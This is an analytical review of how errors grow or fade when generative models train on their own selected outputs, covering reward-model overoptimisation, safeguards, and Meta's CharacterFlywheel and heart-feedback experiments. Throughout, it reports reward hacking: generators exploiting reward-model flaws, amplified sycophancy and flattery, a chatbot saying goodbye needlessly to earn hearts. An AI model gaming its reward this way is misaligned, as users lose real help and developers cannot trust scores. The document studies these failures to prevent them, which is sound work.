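Drift is faster when users choose from more outputs. In the toy example, five rounds would raise the share of compliments from 20% to 39% if users chose between two outputs, and to 65% if they chose from a very large number. With a very large number of outputs, t rounds have the same effect as one round of KL-penalised training with β at 1/t. One round of reinforcement learning with β at 0.2 would therefore also raise the share to 65%, so a developer can produce several rounds' worth of drift in a single round by setting β low.

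Ferbach and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When they favoured images that a classifier labelled as aeroplanes, the generator was producing almost nothing else within ten rounds. In another test, they favoured images that the classifier was confident about, whatever the class. The class proportions still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A developer reading the selection rule would have had no reason to expect this, because the rule did not refer to class.

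Adding real photographs kept the classes roughly equal. When two thirds of each training set were real photographs, the average reward still rose before levelling off. The toy model behaves similarly. If two thirds of its training data always come from the original mixture, which contains 20% compliments, a selector with *a* = 0.6 raises the share of compliments only to about 22%, where it settles.

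### When tastes change too

The toy model keeps *a* fixed, but people may come to like what they see often. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this effect by moving users' preferences a little towards the generator's average output after each round. A feature that most outputs share can then become popular simply because it is common, so a selector that starts neutral may not stay neutral. Wei and colleagues prove that when the generator trains only on its own selected outputs, any distinct kind of output can take over completely if it starts with a large enough lead in both the outputs and users' preferences.

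They also used CIFAR-10. When simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, these rose from about 10% of the images to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When the users initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. This is weak evidence about changing tastes, because the users strongly favoured one class from the start and their preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the generator's average in each round. A fixed preference would probably have produced much the same result.

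The experiments are a better guide to how much outside data a loop needs. With 90% real images, the classes stayed nearly equal whichever one users preferred. With 50%, four classes that users did not favour still each made up 6 to 8% of the images after 20 rounds. Wei and colleagues' proof that the loop settles at a single outcome requires far more outside data. With the experiment's settings, the proof would hold only if fewer than one training example in ten billion came from the generator.

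### When retraining fails to correct the reward model

In a preference loop, the developer retrains the reward model on new comparisons each round, which should bring a back towards 0.5 or below. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) describe how this can fail. Standard training treats the reward model as fixed, although the generator's outputs will become the reward model's next training data. They call it "alignment collapse" when the generator exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting outputs reinforces those errors.

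In one demonstration, a generator chose points in a ten-dimensional space where true quality peaked sharply at one location. It added five points in each of 4,000 iterations, and the reward model, a small neural network, learned from the exact quality of the 50 most recent points. The generator moved towards the peak at first and then drifted away.

The labels in this experiment were correct and recent, so neither biased raters nor old data can have caused the collapse. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality, and a larger one often improved the result substantially. A simple reward model may be unable to lower its scores for the current outputs without disturbing its scores for others, and more ratings won't fix that.

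It is hard to say how often this happens in practice. A memory of 50 examples discards almost all of the reward model's past training data, whereas most of the language-model projects described earlier keep their old comparisons. Gauthier and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter language model, but compared the standard loop only with modified versions of it. The modified versions did better, but that doesn't show that the standard loop made its generator worse over time.

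### Evidence that traits mostly persist or fade

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's tendencies keep growing when it trains on its own outputs, and found that they mostly don't. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.

The team trained each language model on a small set of examples to give it one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism, a mystical tone or pessimism about Nvidia's shares. In each later cycle, they trained the original model on outputs from the previous cycle's model. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait out of 100. The team counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's score.

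When the models learned from free-form documents, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials. Growth was also rare, and fragile, when the models learned from chat answers. Superstitious optimism grew in one series that began with 24 examples, but with 26 it faded almost to nothing by the sixth cycle. The team then repeated the cases that had shown growth, using the same first model and new random seeds. Sycophancy grew again in five of ten attempts and superstitious optimism in none. When the team also retrained the first model, the growth almost never came back. With larger samples, traits held steady, in some runs for 20 cycles.

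Models usually became less coherent as a trait grew. One model reached nearly the maximum score for superstitious optimism by answering mostly in lucky emojis. A developer would notice that quickly, and people would be unlikely to choose such answers.

The toy model fits these results. Nobody selected among the outputs, which corresponds to a = 0.5, so a trait's share should change only through copying errors and chance. Chance matters more in small samples. If 20% of a model's outputs show a trait, the share in a sample of 30 has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, compared with about 1 point in a sample of 1,000. This would explain why growth appeared mainly with small samples and seldom recurred.

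Roe and colleagues' experiments with DPO turned out differently. In each cycle, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, and training continued from the latest model. The trait reliably grew across a wide range of settings, in some runs to an extreme. The answers mostly stayed coherent by GPT-4o-mini's scores, but their sentences became much shorter. When each cycle instead restarted from the original model, the trait mostly did not grow. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset per cycle, and the growth stopped after the second cycle.

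In this experiment, the newer model's answer was labeled the winner in every pair by design, as if users always liked the latest version better. No rater or reward model compared the answers. Every label therefore favored whatever set the newer model apart from the original. Real raters are rarely so consistent. The experiment shows that steady selection in one direction can amplify a trait, but not how often a real loop selects that way.

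The document and chat experiments also had no reward model. They are good evidence that training on its own outputs is not enough to make a model's trait grow, but they don't test a loop in which a weak reward model chooses what to reinforce. The success of restarting also doesn't fully carry over to a preference loop. In Roe and colleagues' setup, a restarted model learned only from the latest answers. In a preference loop, a restarted generator trains against a reward model, and if that model still favours a trait, the generator can acquire it again within one round. The study was also fairly small, with 12 test questions per trait and modest amounts of training data.

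### When errors grow, persist or fade

An error grows when selection repeatedly favours outputs that contain it. This can happen because raters like the error, because the reward model has inferred the wrong preferences from their choices, or because the error tends to occur with something they do want. The error grows faster when the developer trains the generator heavily in each round, starts each round from the latest generator and adds no data from outside the loop. More ratings help if the reward model has inferred the wrong preferences, but may not help if raters like the error or the reward model is too simple to represent what they want.

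An error persists when selection neither favors nor penalizes it and training continues from the latest generator. It also persists when every output contains it, for example when every answer to the tap water question recommends boiling.

While training continues from the latest generator, an error fades only if outputs without it still appear in the comparisons, raters prefer those outputs, and the reward model learns that preference. Learning it can take several rounds if the developer pools old and new comparisons. Suppose that, in pairs where only one output contained compliments, raters chose that output 60% of the time for four rounds and 35% of the time afterward. With equal numbers of these pairs in every round, compliments would continue to spread for two rounds after raters turned against them.

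## What keeps those errors in check?

The simplest safeguard against a flawed reward model is to train less on it, either by raising the KL penalty or by stopping early. This limits how far the generator can move towards outputs that the reward model overrates, but it also holds the generator back from better outputs.

### KL penalties and early stopping

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) derives how much quality a generator loses by training on an imperfect score. The loss depends on e^(error/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, so the same scoring error does exponentially more harm when the penalty is weaker.

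Suppose the tap water question gets three kinds of answer. Ordinary answers have a score of 0 and a quality of 0, and good ones have a score of 1 and a quality of 1. Answers like C have a score of 2 but a quality of −3. The ideal solution to the KL-penalised objective then gives these results:

| β | Ordinary answers | Good answers | Answers like C | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.9% | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0.09 |
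| 1 | 78.3% | 21.1% | 0.6% | 0.19 |
| 0.4 | 42.2% | 50.9% | 6.9% | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 2.5% | 36.8% | 60.7% | −1.45 |

Lowering β from 1 to 0.4 improves the generator, but lowering it again to 0.2 ruins it. The reward model's average score rises all the way down the table, so it can't be used to detect the damage.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that a developer can estimate a table like this before training, using only the starting generator's outputs, if each has a score and a trustworthy quality rating. The developer weights every output by e^(score/β) and compares the weighted average quality with the ordinary average. In their tests, which measured gains in score, the estimates usually settled with fewer than 1,000 outputs per prompt, but needed more when β was small. Part of the difficulty is that a sample can miss rare faults. A sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing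 no answer like C, and the estimate would then favour the weakest penalty.

The same team compared several methods with the highest score gain possible at each KL divergence. Best-of-n sampling came close to this limit. PPO, DPO and GRPO (a relative of PPO that compares each output with others for the same prompt) all fell well short. A developer who limits KL divergence therefore gets less improvement from these three methods than that divergence allows. Best-of-n sampling is hardly a practical replacement, since it needed almost 10,000 outputs per request to approach the limit at high divergence.

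A strong penalty limits improvement most when the starting generator is poor. If the generator gives the correct answer, that boiling does not remove lead, only once in 1,000 tries, the reward model may rightly score it one point above the rest and still have little effect. Training with β at 0.4 would raise that answer's share to just 1.2%.

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) describes this problem in school mathematics. A 2-billion-parameter model wrote example solutions, many of them wrong, and a 7-billion-parameter model learned from them. The larger model then trained with DPO on comparisons of its own solutions. Weaker penalties gave better results when the comparisons were always correct, but weak penalties left the model worse than before DPO when a classifier built on the small model made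 the comparisons. With that classifier, only a narrow range of strong penalties helped, and those left most of the errors from the bad examples uncorrected.

Early stopping involves the same trade-off. The developer can't use the reward model's own score to decide when to stop, so they need another measure of quality. A cruder rule is to distrust any new version that the reward model scores too highly, and Meta sets a ceiling on reward-model win rates for this reason.

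### Ensembles and worst-case scoring

Another early idea was to score every output with several reward models and be cautious where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random seed.

They tried the average and the lowest score, which Wolf and colleagues later applied across rounds, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose all five models score answer A at 1.2, while answer C gets 4.0, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5. One faulty model lifts C's average to 1.5, ahead of A. Subtracting half the variance lowers it to about 0.7, so this rule would favour A, as would the lowest score.

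The experiment used a 1.4-billion-parameter generator, mostly with 44-million-parameter reward models. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model took the place of raters. In some runs, the team reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-n sampling, neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation, even with 12,500 outputs to choose from. Using the average did lead to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones.

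With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not end it. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) prevented it with almost no loss in performance. With a single reward model, preventing it required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. The best argument for ensembles is that they let the developer use a smaller KL penalty.

Results were less encouraging with human preference data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) suspected that reward models built on the same pretrained model would make the same mistakes. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then made five reward models from each. The reward models' accuracy on ordinary test pairs barely varied, but two with different pretraining disagreed on the best of 16 outputs more than half the time.

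Ensembles of these reward models worked better when their members did not share pretraining. When the largest models were used to pick summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model rated the picks above ordinary summaries 85.3% of the time for a single model, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining, and 90% for an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately.

But Eisenstein and colleagues also found five faults that no ensemble prevented:

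- A chat assistant put about half its answers in the form of a list.
- Summaries trained for general quality doubled in length.
- The same summaries copied much longer passages from the original post.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became very short.
- They also left out numbers, which removed one way of being wrong.

Raters had shown no preference for lists, which made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Yet all the reward models gave lists higher scores once the generator moved away from that data. Disagreement between the reward models is a useful warning near the rated outputs, but further out they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

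Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a version of this result for average scores. If the reward models' errors are independent and training reaches the ideal solution, a larger ensemble brings the generator closer to the one that a perfect reward model would produce. With n reward models, the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many. If the models share an error, the generator instead approaches the one that a reward model with exactly that error would produce.

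The proof doesn't help much in estimating how many models a developer needs, because it relies on a bound with a constant that can be as large as e^(2s/β)/β, where s is the largest score. If s is 2 and β is 0.2, the constant can exceed two billion.

Ensembles also take more memory and computation, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out. Ensemble members that were pretrained separately are the least likely to share errors, but few developers have the resources to pretrain five models for this purpose.

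### Refitting the reward model to old labels

A reward model that is too simple to match people's preferences everywhere has to compromise. Ordinary training makes it most accurate on the outputs that people rated, which came from the starting generator. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, move this compromise towards the current generator's outputs without collecting new labels. They do it by giving each old comparison a weight:

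weight = (new ÷ old probability of the chosen output) × (new ÷ old probability of the rejected output)

If the trained generator gives answer A half as often as before and answer C 60 times as often, a comparison of A and C counts 30 times as much (0.5 × 60) in training the reward model. With enough data, this weighting produces the reward model that best fits comparisons of the new generator's outputs.

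The team trained a generator on 100,000 samples, refitted the reward model with the new weights and continued training, for two or three stages in total. At each stage, they measured KL divergence from the latest generator instead of the original, since the refitted reward model should be most accurate near the latest one.

A public reward model with 8 billion parameters, instead of human raters, compared the trained generators' outputs with reference answers. Across four generators of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, win rates on summarisation were 9 to 28 percentage points higher with three stages than with standard reinforcement learning. On a chatbot task, the two generators tested gained about 3 points. Most of these results come from a single training run.

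The weighting may account for only a small part of the gain. In a separate comparison on summarisation, standard PPO won 59.6% of the time. Moving the reference point for KL divergence while keeping the old reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from allowing the generator to move further in stages. The remaining 4 points are hard to distinguish from chance, because each figure is from one run and repeated runs of PPO elsewhere in the paper had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Weakening the original KL penalty also helped, but less than the full method did.

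The language-model experiments also used a much weaker version of the correction. The probability of a whole answer can change by a huge factor, so a few comparisons could outweigh all the others. To prevent this, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.01. Only weights far more extreme than that still had much effect.

Reweighting also can't add preferences missing from the old labels. If no rater ever saw an answer like C, reweighting can't train the reward model to reject it. The method is most useful when the old comparisons include a few outputs like the new ones and the developer still knows how probable each rated output was under the generator that produced it.

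### A reward model that follows a video generator

Labels can go out of date very quickly in video generation. *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, which turns random noise into a video over many small steps, working on a compressed form of the video. CORE's reward model scores that compressed form while it is still noisy, which avoids the computation needed to produce the finished video. It also lets training adjust the generator directly in the direction that raises the score fastest.

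With a fixed reward model and no other safeguard, the videos began to blur after about 15 updates and collapsed by update 100. Continuing to train on real videos slowed the decline. Over 1,000 updates, the average score rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while the share of videos with clear motion fell from 68% to 28%. By update 500, the generator was producing kinds of videos that the reward model had never learned to judge, and the reward model scored them well above real ones (0.75 versus 0.55).

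Su and colleagues' method, CoRE, updates the reward model ten times before each generator update. Each training example contains three videos: a good real one, a poor real one (with unstable motion, for example) and one that the current generator has just made for the same prompt. The reward model minimises

−ln P(good real video beats generated video) − 0.5 × ln P(good real video beats poor real video)

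where P is the Bradley-Terry probability. Without the poor real videos, the reward model could do well by learning to recognise generated video, and the generator would learn to look real without looking good.

The generator's target score is also limited to that of the good real video, so it gains nothing by scoring higher. Two further terms keep its outputs close to real videos, one in the features that the reward model uses and the other through ordinary video training.

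These limits were essential because updating the reward model was not enough to prevent collapse. In a version that kept updating the reward model but dropped the limits, motion increased at first, with 90% of videos moving at update 300, but only 19% were moving by update 750. Scores for consistency between frames rose over the same period, because a still video is perfectly consistent.

With CoRE, 87% of videos had clear motion after 600 updates, and the average of six quality measures rose from 81.4 to 84.1. But image quality fell from 67.9 to 64.4, and subjects changed more from frame to frame. On the full VBench test, which also checks whether a video matches its prompt, the total score rose from 83.96 to 84.92. The size of the gain is uncertain because two other runs with the same generator objective, listed in the paper's appendix, averaged 81.0 and 81.4 on the six measures, no better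 than the starting model.

CoRE needs no new human ratings because it assumes that a good real video is always better than a generated one. That assumption works while the generator is worse than its training videos. Once the generator makes a better video, the label is wrong and training discourages the improvement. The method therefore suits an early video generator better than a chatbot whose answers already surpass most of its training examples.

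### Penalties that change during training

A developer can keep the reward model fixed and subtract points for the faults that it rewards. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a method called Dynalize. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent outputs with their scores and looks for a fault that the high-scoring ones share. It can then add one penalty to a list, describing the fault precisely enough to check for it in a single output. A smaller model checks every output against the whole list, and each fault found in an output lowers its score by half a point. Penalties leave the list when the sampled outputs no longer trigger them.

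The team tested this on a 35-billion-parameter generator in two tasks where no program can check the answer. In one, the generator replied to patients as a counsellor, and the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' annotations. In the other, it wrote short stories, and the reward model was a public one trained on people's preferences. Language models judged the results on separate benchmarks.

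| Training and checkpoint | Counselling (1 to 6) | Stories (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only, after 200 steps | 3.37 | 54.8 |
| Reward model only, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 58.9 |
| With penalties, after 200 steps | 3.80 | 60.5 |
| With penalties, best checkpoint | 3.92 | 62.1 |

Training on the reward model alone improved both generators for a while and then made them worse, even as the reward model scored them higher. Stopping at the best checkpoint would have recovered nearly three quarters of the difference between the two final generators in each task. The penalties did better than early stopping and made the choice of stopping point less critical.

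The faults spread widely when nothing penalised them. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Neither habit would matter much in a single output, and a reward model that scores one output at a time can't detect that the generator has used the same opening thousands of times.

Letting the generator hold longer conversations with a simulated patient did not solve the problem, even though the reward model could then see earlier replies. Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 new pairs for the counselling task to the original 30,000 or so examples. Each new pair set a high-scoring reply with none of the known faults against a reply with at least one. Retraining raised the reward model's accuracy on its test set only from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained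 a generator against the retrained model, quality again rose and then fell while the score kept climbing.

The accuracy figures alone don't show that the repair failed, since the test set may contain few examples of these faults. The faults that appeared next are better evidence, because they were mostly different from the earlier ones. This suggests that the reward model learned from the new pairs and that the generator then exploited other weaknesses in it. A developer should therefore expect to repeat such repairs, and a single round is no reason to relax other limits.

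Dynalize can act only after a fault has appeared in several outputs, and it relies on the language model's judgment of what counts as a fault. One of its penalties applies to counsellors who qualify an observation before making it, which a careful human counsellor might do on purpose. The model that proposed the penalties also judged the main benchmark results. Two other language models gave similar verdicts on the counselling conversations, which makes simple favouritism unlikely, but all three could share preferences that patients and psychologists don't.

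### Using comparisons to repair the examples

All the safeguards so far accept that comparisons will train a reward model or drive DPO. Ye and colleagues argue that when supervision is unreliable, comparisons are more useful for correcting the examples that the generator imitates. Their method, iterative label refinement, repeats these steps:

1. Split the example answers into two halves and train a separate model to imitate each half.
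2. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it did not train on.
3. Ask a rater to compare each new answer with the existing example.
4. Replace the examples that lost, starting with the clearest cases and changing at most 15% of the dataset.
5. Train a new generator from the original pretrained model on the revised examples.

Splitting the data matters because a model tends to repeat the mistakes in its training examples when given the same prompts. On other prompts, it often does better than those examples, since it learns the general pattern more readily than scattered errors. The dataset improves as long as the rater chooses the better answer more often than not.

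This approach avoids the dilemma over the KL penalty. The new generator can differ greatly from the previous one because it starts again from the pretrained model. It also learns by imitating answers that won a comparison, so it has no score to over-optimize.

Ye and colleagues compared label refinement with repeated rounds of DPO on mathematics, database queries and safe instruction following. Smaller models supplied the flawed examples and comparisons. Label refinement did better in all four combinations of task and model size, while DPO improved the generator little or not at all and sometimes made it worse. Replacing examples without using any comparisons also lowered performance, so even unreliable raters helped.

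A small study with people had a similar result. Workers had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 example answers and up to a minute for each comparison. One worker, asked to explain a random forest (a machine-learning method), described an unmapped forest in nature. A rater later replaced this with the model's correct explanation. Over two rounds, a 70-billion-parameter model improved more with label refinement than with DPO at any penalty strength tested, as judged by GPT-4o.

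When both the examples and the comparisons were reliable, DPO worked well and label refinement was unnecessary. The experiments did not test PPO with a separate reward model. The case for label refinement is therefore strongest at a cold start, when hurried or inexpert people have written the examples and the generator may already be able to write better ones. Label refinement does not protect against errors that raters like. If they prefer answer C, it will enter the dataset as an example to imitate.

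### Judgements kept out of training

Each of these safeguards has settings, such as the strength of a penalty or the number of stages. To choose them well, a developer needs a measure of quality that training has not influenced. The most direct measure is a set of human comparisons kept out of the training data for the generator, the reward model and any automatic judge.

Eisenstein and colleagues' results show why separate data matter. They evaluated their generators with a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, and also with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data. PaLM 2's judgments revealed more cases in which further training had made outputs worse, because the large reward model had learned some of the same errors as the small ones.

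Most evidence for the safeguards lacks this check. Coste and colleagues used the same gold reward model to label the training data and judge the results, and so did Ackermann and colleagues in most of their experiments. Those tests can show whether a safeguard limits the trained reward model's errors in predicting the gold model's labels, but not whether the labels were right. The main results for CoRE and Dynalize come from automatic benchmarks. Ye and colleagues had firmer evidence for mathematics and database queries, where they could check outputs against known answers.

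In fresh comparisons, the usual raters would notice habits they dislike, such as thousands of replies beginning with "Okay", if they saw several outputs together, but they would miss the problem with answer C if they knew nothing about lead. Some held-out judgments should therefore come from people with more time or expertise than the raters who supply the training data. Evaluators should also compare each new generator with the original as well as with its immediate predecessor, so that they can detect slow drift.

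The set of comparisons has to be large enough to reveal a decline. Suppose a generator's win rate against the original falls from 60% to 55% between two checkpoints. With 400 comparisons for each checkpoint, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 percentage points, so the fall could easily be chance. With 1,600 each, the standard error is about 1.7 points, so the fall is unlikely to be chance.

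Held-out judgments also become a less reliable measure of quality each time a developer uses them to make a choice. If ten equally good checkpoints each get 400 comparisons, with independent standard errors of 2.5 points, the one with the highest measured win rate will look almost 4 points better than it is, on average. A developer can use one set of judgments to choose the checkpoint and settings, then collect another set on new prompts to measure the chosen generator's quality.

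## What have loops fed by real users shown?

A company with a popular chatbot or coding tool can run the loop on its own users' conversations and reactions. This data costs little and comes from the people the product is for, but they have no instructions on what to reward. The most detailed public account is *CharacterFlywheel*, a March 2026 report on AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's developers wanted the characters to be engaging, so they had no correct answers to test replies against. Between January 2024 and April 2025 they built 15 versions of the generator, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after.

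### How one version led to the next

The team began each cycle by deploying a new version. Staff and contractors chatted with it through an internal page, and after the launch the public held millions of conversations with it. The team filtered out private or unsafe material, then dropped near-duplicates. It also required at least 10% of the sample to be first turns and capped each character's share at 3%.

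Annotators then ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were. In static annotation, they read a finished conversation and judged its last reply. In interactive annotation, they chatted with the character themselves and judged two replies at every turn. They also flagged needless refusals and stock phrases. The team filtered the pairs by differences in length and number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to score replies on those features alone.

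Two kinds of reward model were trained on these rankings. One scores a single reply, and the other compares two replies and picks the better one. Only the first was used for reinforcement learning, but both were used to evaluate the result, since a generator that has exploited one may not have exploited the other.

The developers went back to Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's general-purpose model, to train the next version. They fine-tuned it on a mixture that included high-scoring replies to recent user messages, used a little DPO for urgent fixes, and finished with reinforcement learning. The loop therefore restarted the generator and kept the old comparisons, the combination that did best in Wolf and colleagues' small simulation. Some tendencies could still carry over, because the high-scoring replies came from a pool of models that included a larger series built in the same way.

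Finally, the team ran an A/B test. For a week, typically 10% of users got the new version and another 10% kept the current one. Engagement breadth measures how many users were active in an average period. Engagement depth measures how much people used the characters, counting only those who used them at all, so it can rise simply because casual users leave. Suppose five casual users send 2 messages each and five keen ones send 20, an average of 11. If three casual users leave, the average rises to almost 15, although nobody is sending more messages.

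### Annotators' preferences and users' signals

Annotators' rankings supplied the main reward because the team could control their quality. The team also trained models to predict five signals from users: carrying on the conversation within ten minutes, a "love" emoji, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and a written comment. In the end it used only the predictions for continuing and thumbs-up, and only to help choose replies for the generator to imitate. The developers give four reasons for keeping these signals out of reinforcement learning:

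- Users often ignore a clarifying question and give the thumbs-up to the final answer, so the prediction favours long answers over questions.
- Users tend to react at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the prediction favours flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between, say, romantic role-play and image requests. A model can predict reactions by recognising the type of conversation without judging the reply.
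- A reaction can reflect how the user felt about earlier turns.

Annotators' labels are noisy too. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair, and the team trained a reward model on the pairs where all three agreed. On test pairs with one randomly chosen label, this model did no better than an untrained one (both 59.0%). On test pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9%. Noisy test labels had hidden the improvement. If single labels are right 70% of the time, a real gain from 67% to 71% is measured as only 1.6 points.

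But single labels were good enough for training. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair reached 71.0% accuracy on the unanimous test pairs. A team with a fixed budget might collect one label per training pair and save repeated labels for the test set. The developers warn that single labels may not be enough for factual questions, where agreement matters more.

On later batches, the reward models were less accurate for interactive conversations (roughly 50 to 55%) than for static ones (55 to 60%). The low accuracy appeared within weeks, as the reward model trained on data up to September 2024 ranked only 50.3% of October's interactive pairs correctly. Adding December's batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch from 61.9% to 74.2% for static conversations and from 54.6% to 66.9% for interactive ones. This improvement means label noise can't be the whole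 reason for the low scores.

### Eight public versions

After the launch, the A/B tests compared each version with the one then in use. The last two columns show the win rate, or how often a reward model preferred each version's replies to the previous version's.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user-traffic reward model | Win rate, internal reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
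| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

*CharacterFlywheel* reports that seven of eight versions raised both breadth and depth. Its table shows that only six did, because version 8 lost a little breadth and version 12 lost depth. Four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14) improved both by more than chance would easily explain. This is still a good record for changes tested on real users.

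It is harder to say how much of the gain came from preference data, because the developers attribute some of it to new picture features. Version 9 let users ask for pictures, and the developers credit this feature with the version's entire gain, a 1.7% rise in breadth. In version 10, characters began to send pictures without being asked, which the developers call the main reason for that version's improvement.

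Tests that changed only one factor are more informative. The team compared training the same starting model on prompts from conversations with the latest version and on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The recent prompts led to 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth. This is direct evidence from real users that a loop benefits from recent conversations, but it does not show whether recent ratings help too.

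The developers wanted to train on prompts that the generator handled badly, and first selected those with low average scores. But the reward model gave lower scores to longer conversations, so this rule selected four times too many role-play and romantic ones. They switched to prompts on which the generator's replies varied most in score. Razin and colleagues linked this variation to faster learning.

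A generator can also pick up bad habits from old conversations, even when the reward model doesn't reward them. In one test, the team removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not affect the score. The generator's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps. The developers think this happened because a generator copies the style of earlier turns. In a flywheel, earlier versions of the generator wrote many of those turns, so a habit can persist after it stops being rewarded. The team now cleans up repeated phrases and broken formatting in the prompts as well as in the examples.

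### The twelfth version

Version 12 came out in November 2024, a month after the very successful version 11. The user-traffic reward model rated its replies higher than version 11's in 70.7% of comparisons, the highest win rate so far. The internal reward model did so in only 43.7%. In the A/B test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points.

The developers blame overoptimisation against the user-traffic reward model. They also blame excessive emojis, but their results table shows emojis in 16.7% of version 12's replies, a lower share than in any version before the launch.

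The reward models had overestimated improvement from the start. For versions 2 to 7, they predicted win rates of 54 to 58% over the previous version, but human judges preferred the new version only 50 to 53% of the time. After version 12, the team decided to keep reward-model win rates below 65%, and ideally near 60%. It also began to treat a large gap between the two reward models as a warning.

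Little evidence supports the 65% ceiling. Versions 11 and 14 exceeded it on user traffic, at 66.5% and 68.1%, and both raised engagement substantially. The report's text states that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, but its table shows that version 14 did not. The gap between the reward models distinguishes the one failure, version 12, more clearly, at 27 points compared with no more than 11 for any other version. But with only one failure among eight versions, it is easy to find a rule that fits afterwards.

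All these results come from Meta's account of its own product. Meta gives engagement only as percentage changes, and says that model updates don't explain all of the growth over the period. More importantly, none of the report's metrics measures whether users were better off. Engagement can't show this, since a person may chat for longer because the character is good company, because they are lonely, or because it keeps misunderstanding them. A week is also too short to show whether chatting regularly was good for them.

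### Who reacts, and what a reaction means

Another team at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), did put a user reaction directly into reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart. Users give hearts to only about one message in 1,000, often in emotional conversations or as a friendly goodbye. The team raised the share of replies with hearts in the training data to 10% to give the model enough positive examples.

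The predictions were very good at first. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not trained on them, average predicted scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave. The team then trained three versions with different weights on the heart score, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
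|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart. With the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and in one case it kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

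The reward model correctly predicted that users would give more hearts, but the hearts themselves were a flawed rating. The 28% rise also amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million replies, while the drop in helpfulness could affect every user, including the large majority who never react.

Little is known about who those silent users are. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) studied what encourages people to give feedback. They reviewed 40 products with generative features, 8 of which had no way to give feedback, and had 24 eBay staff assess a selection. They then asked 13 eBay users to report imaginary problems through a prototype form. eBay partly funded the project.

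People were more willing to give feedback when they could see how it would help them and believed that someone would read it. Short lists of ready-made reasons made both seem more likely. Long forms, unclear questions and vague promises to "improve the model" discouraged people. Many products asked for details only after a thumbs-down.

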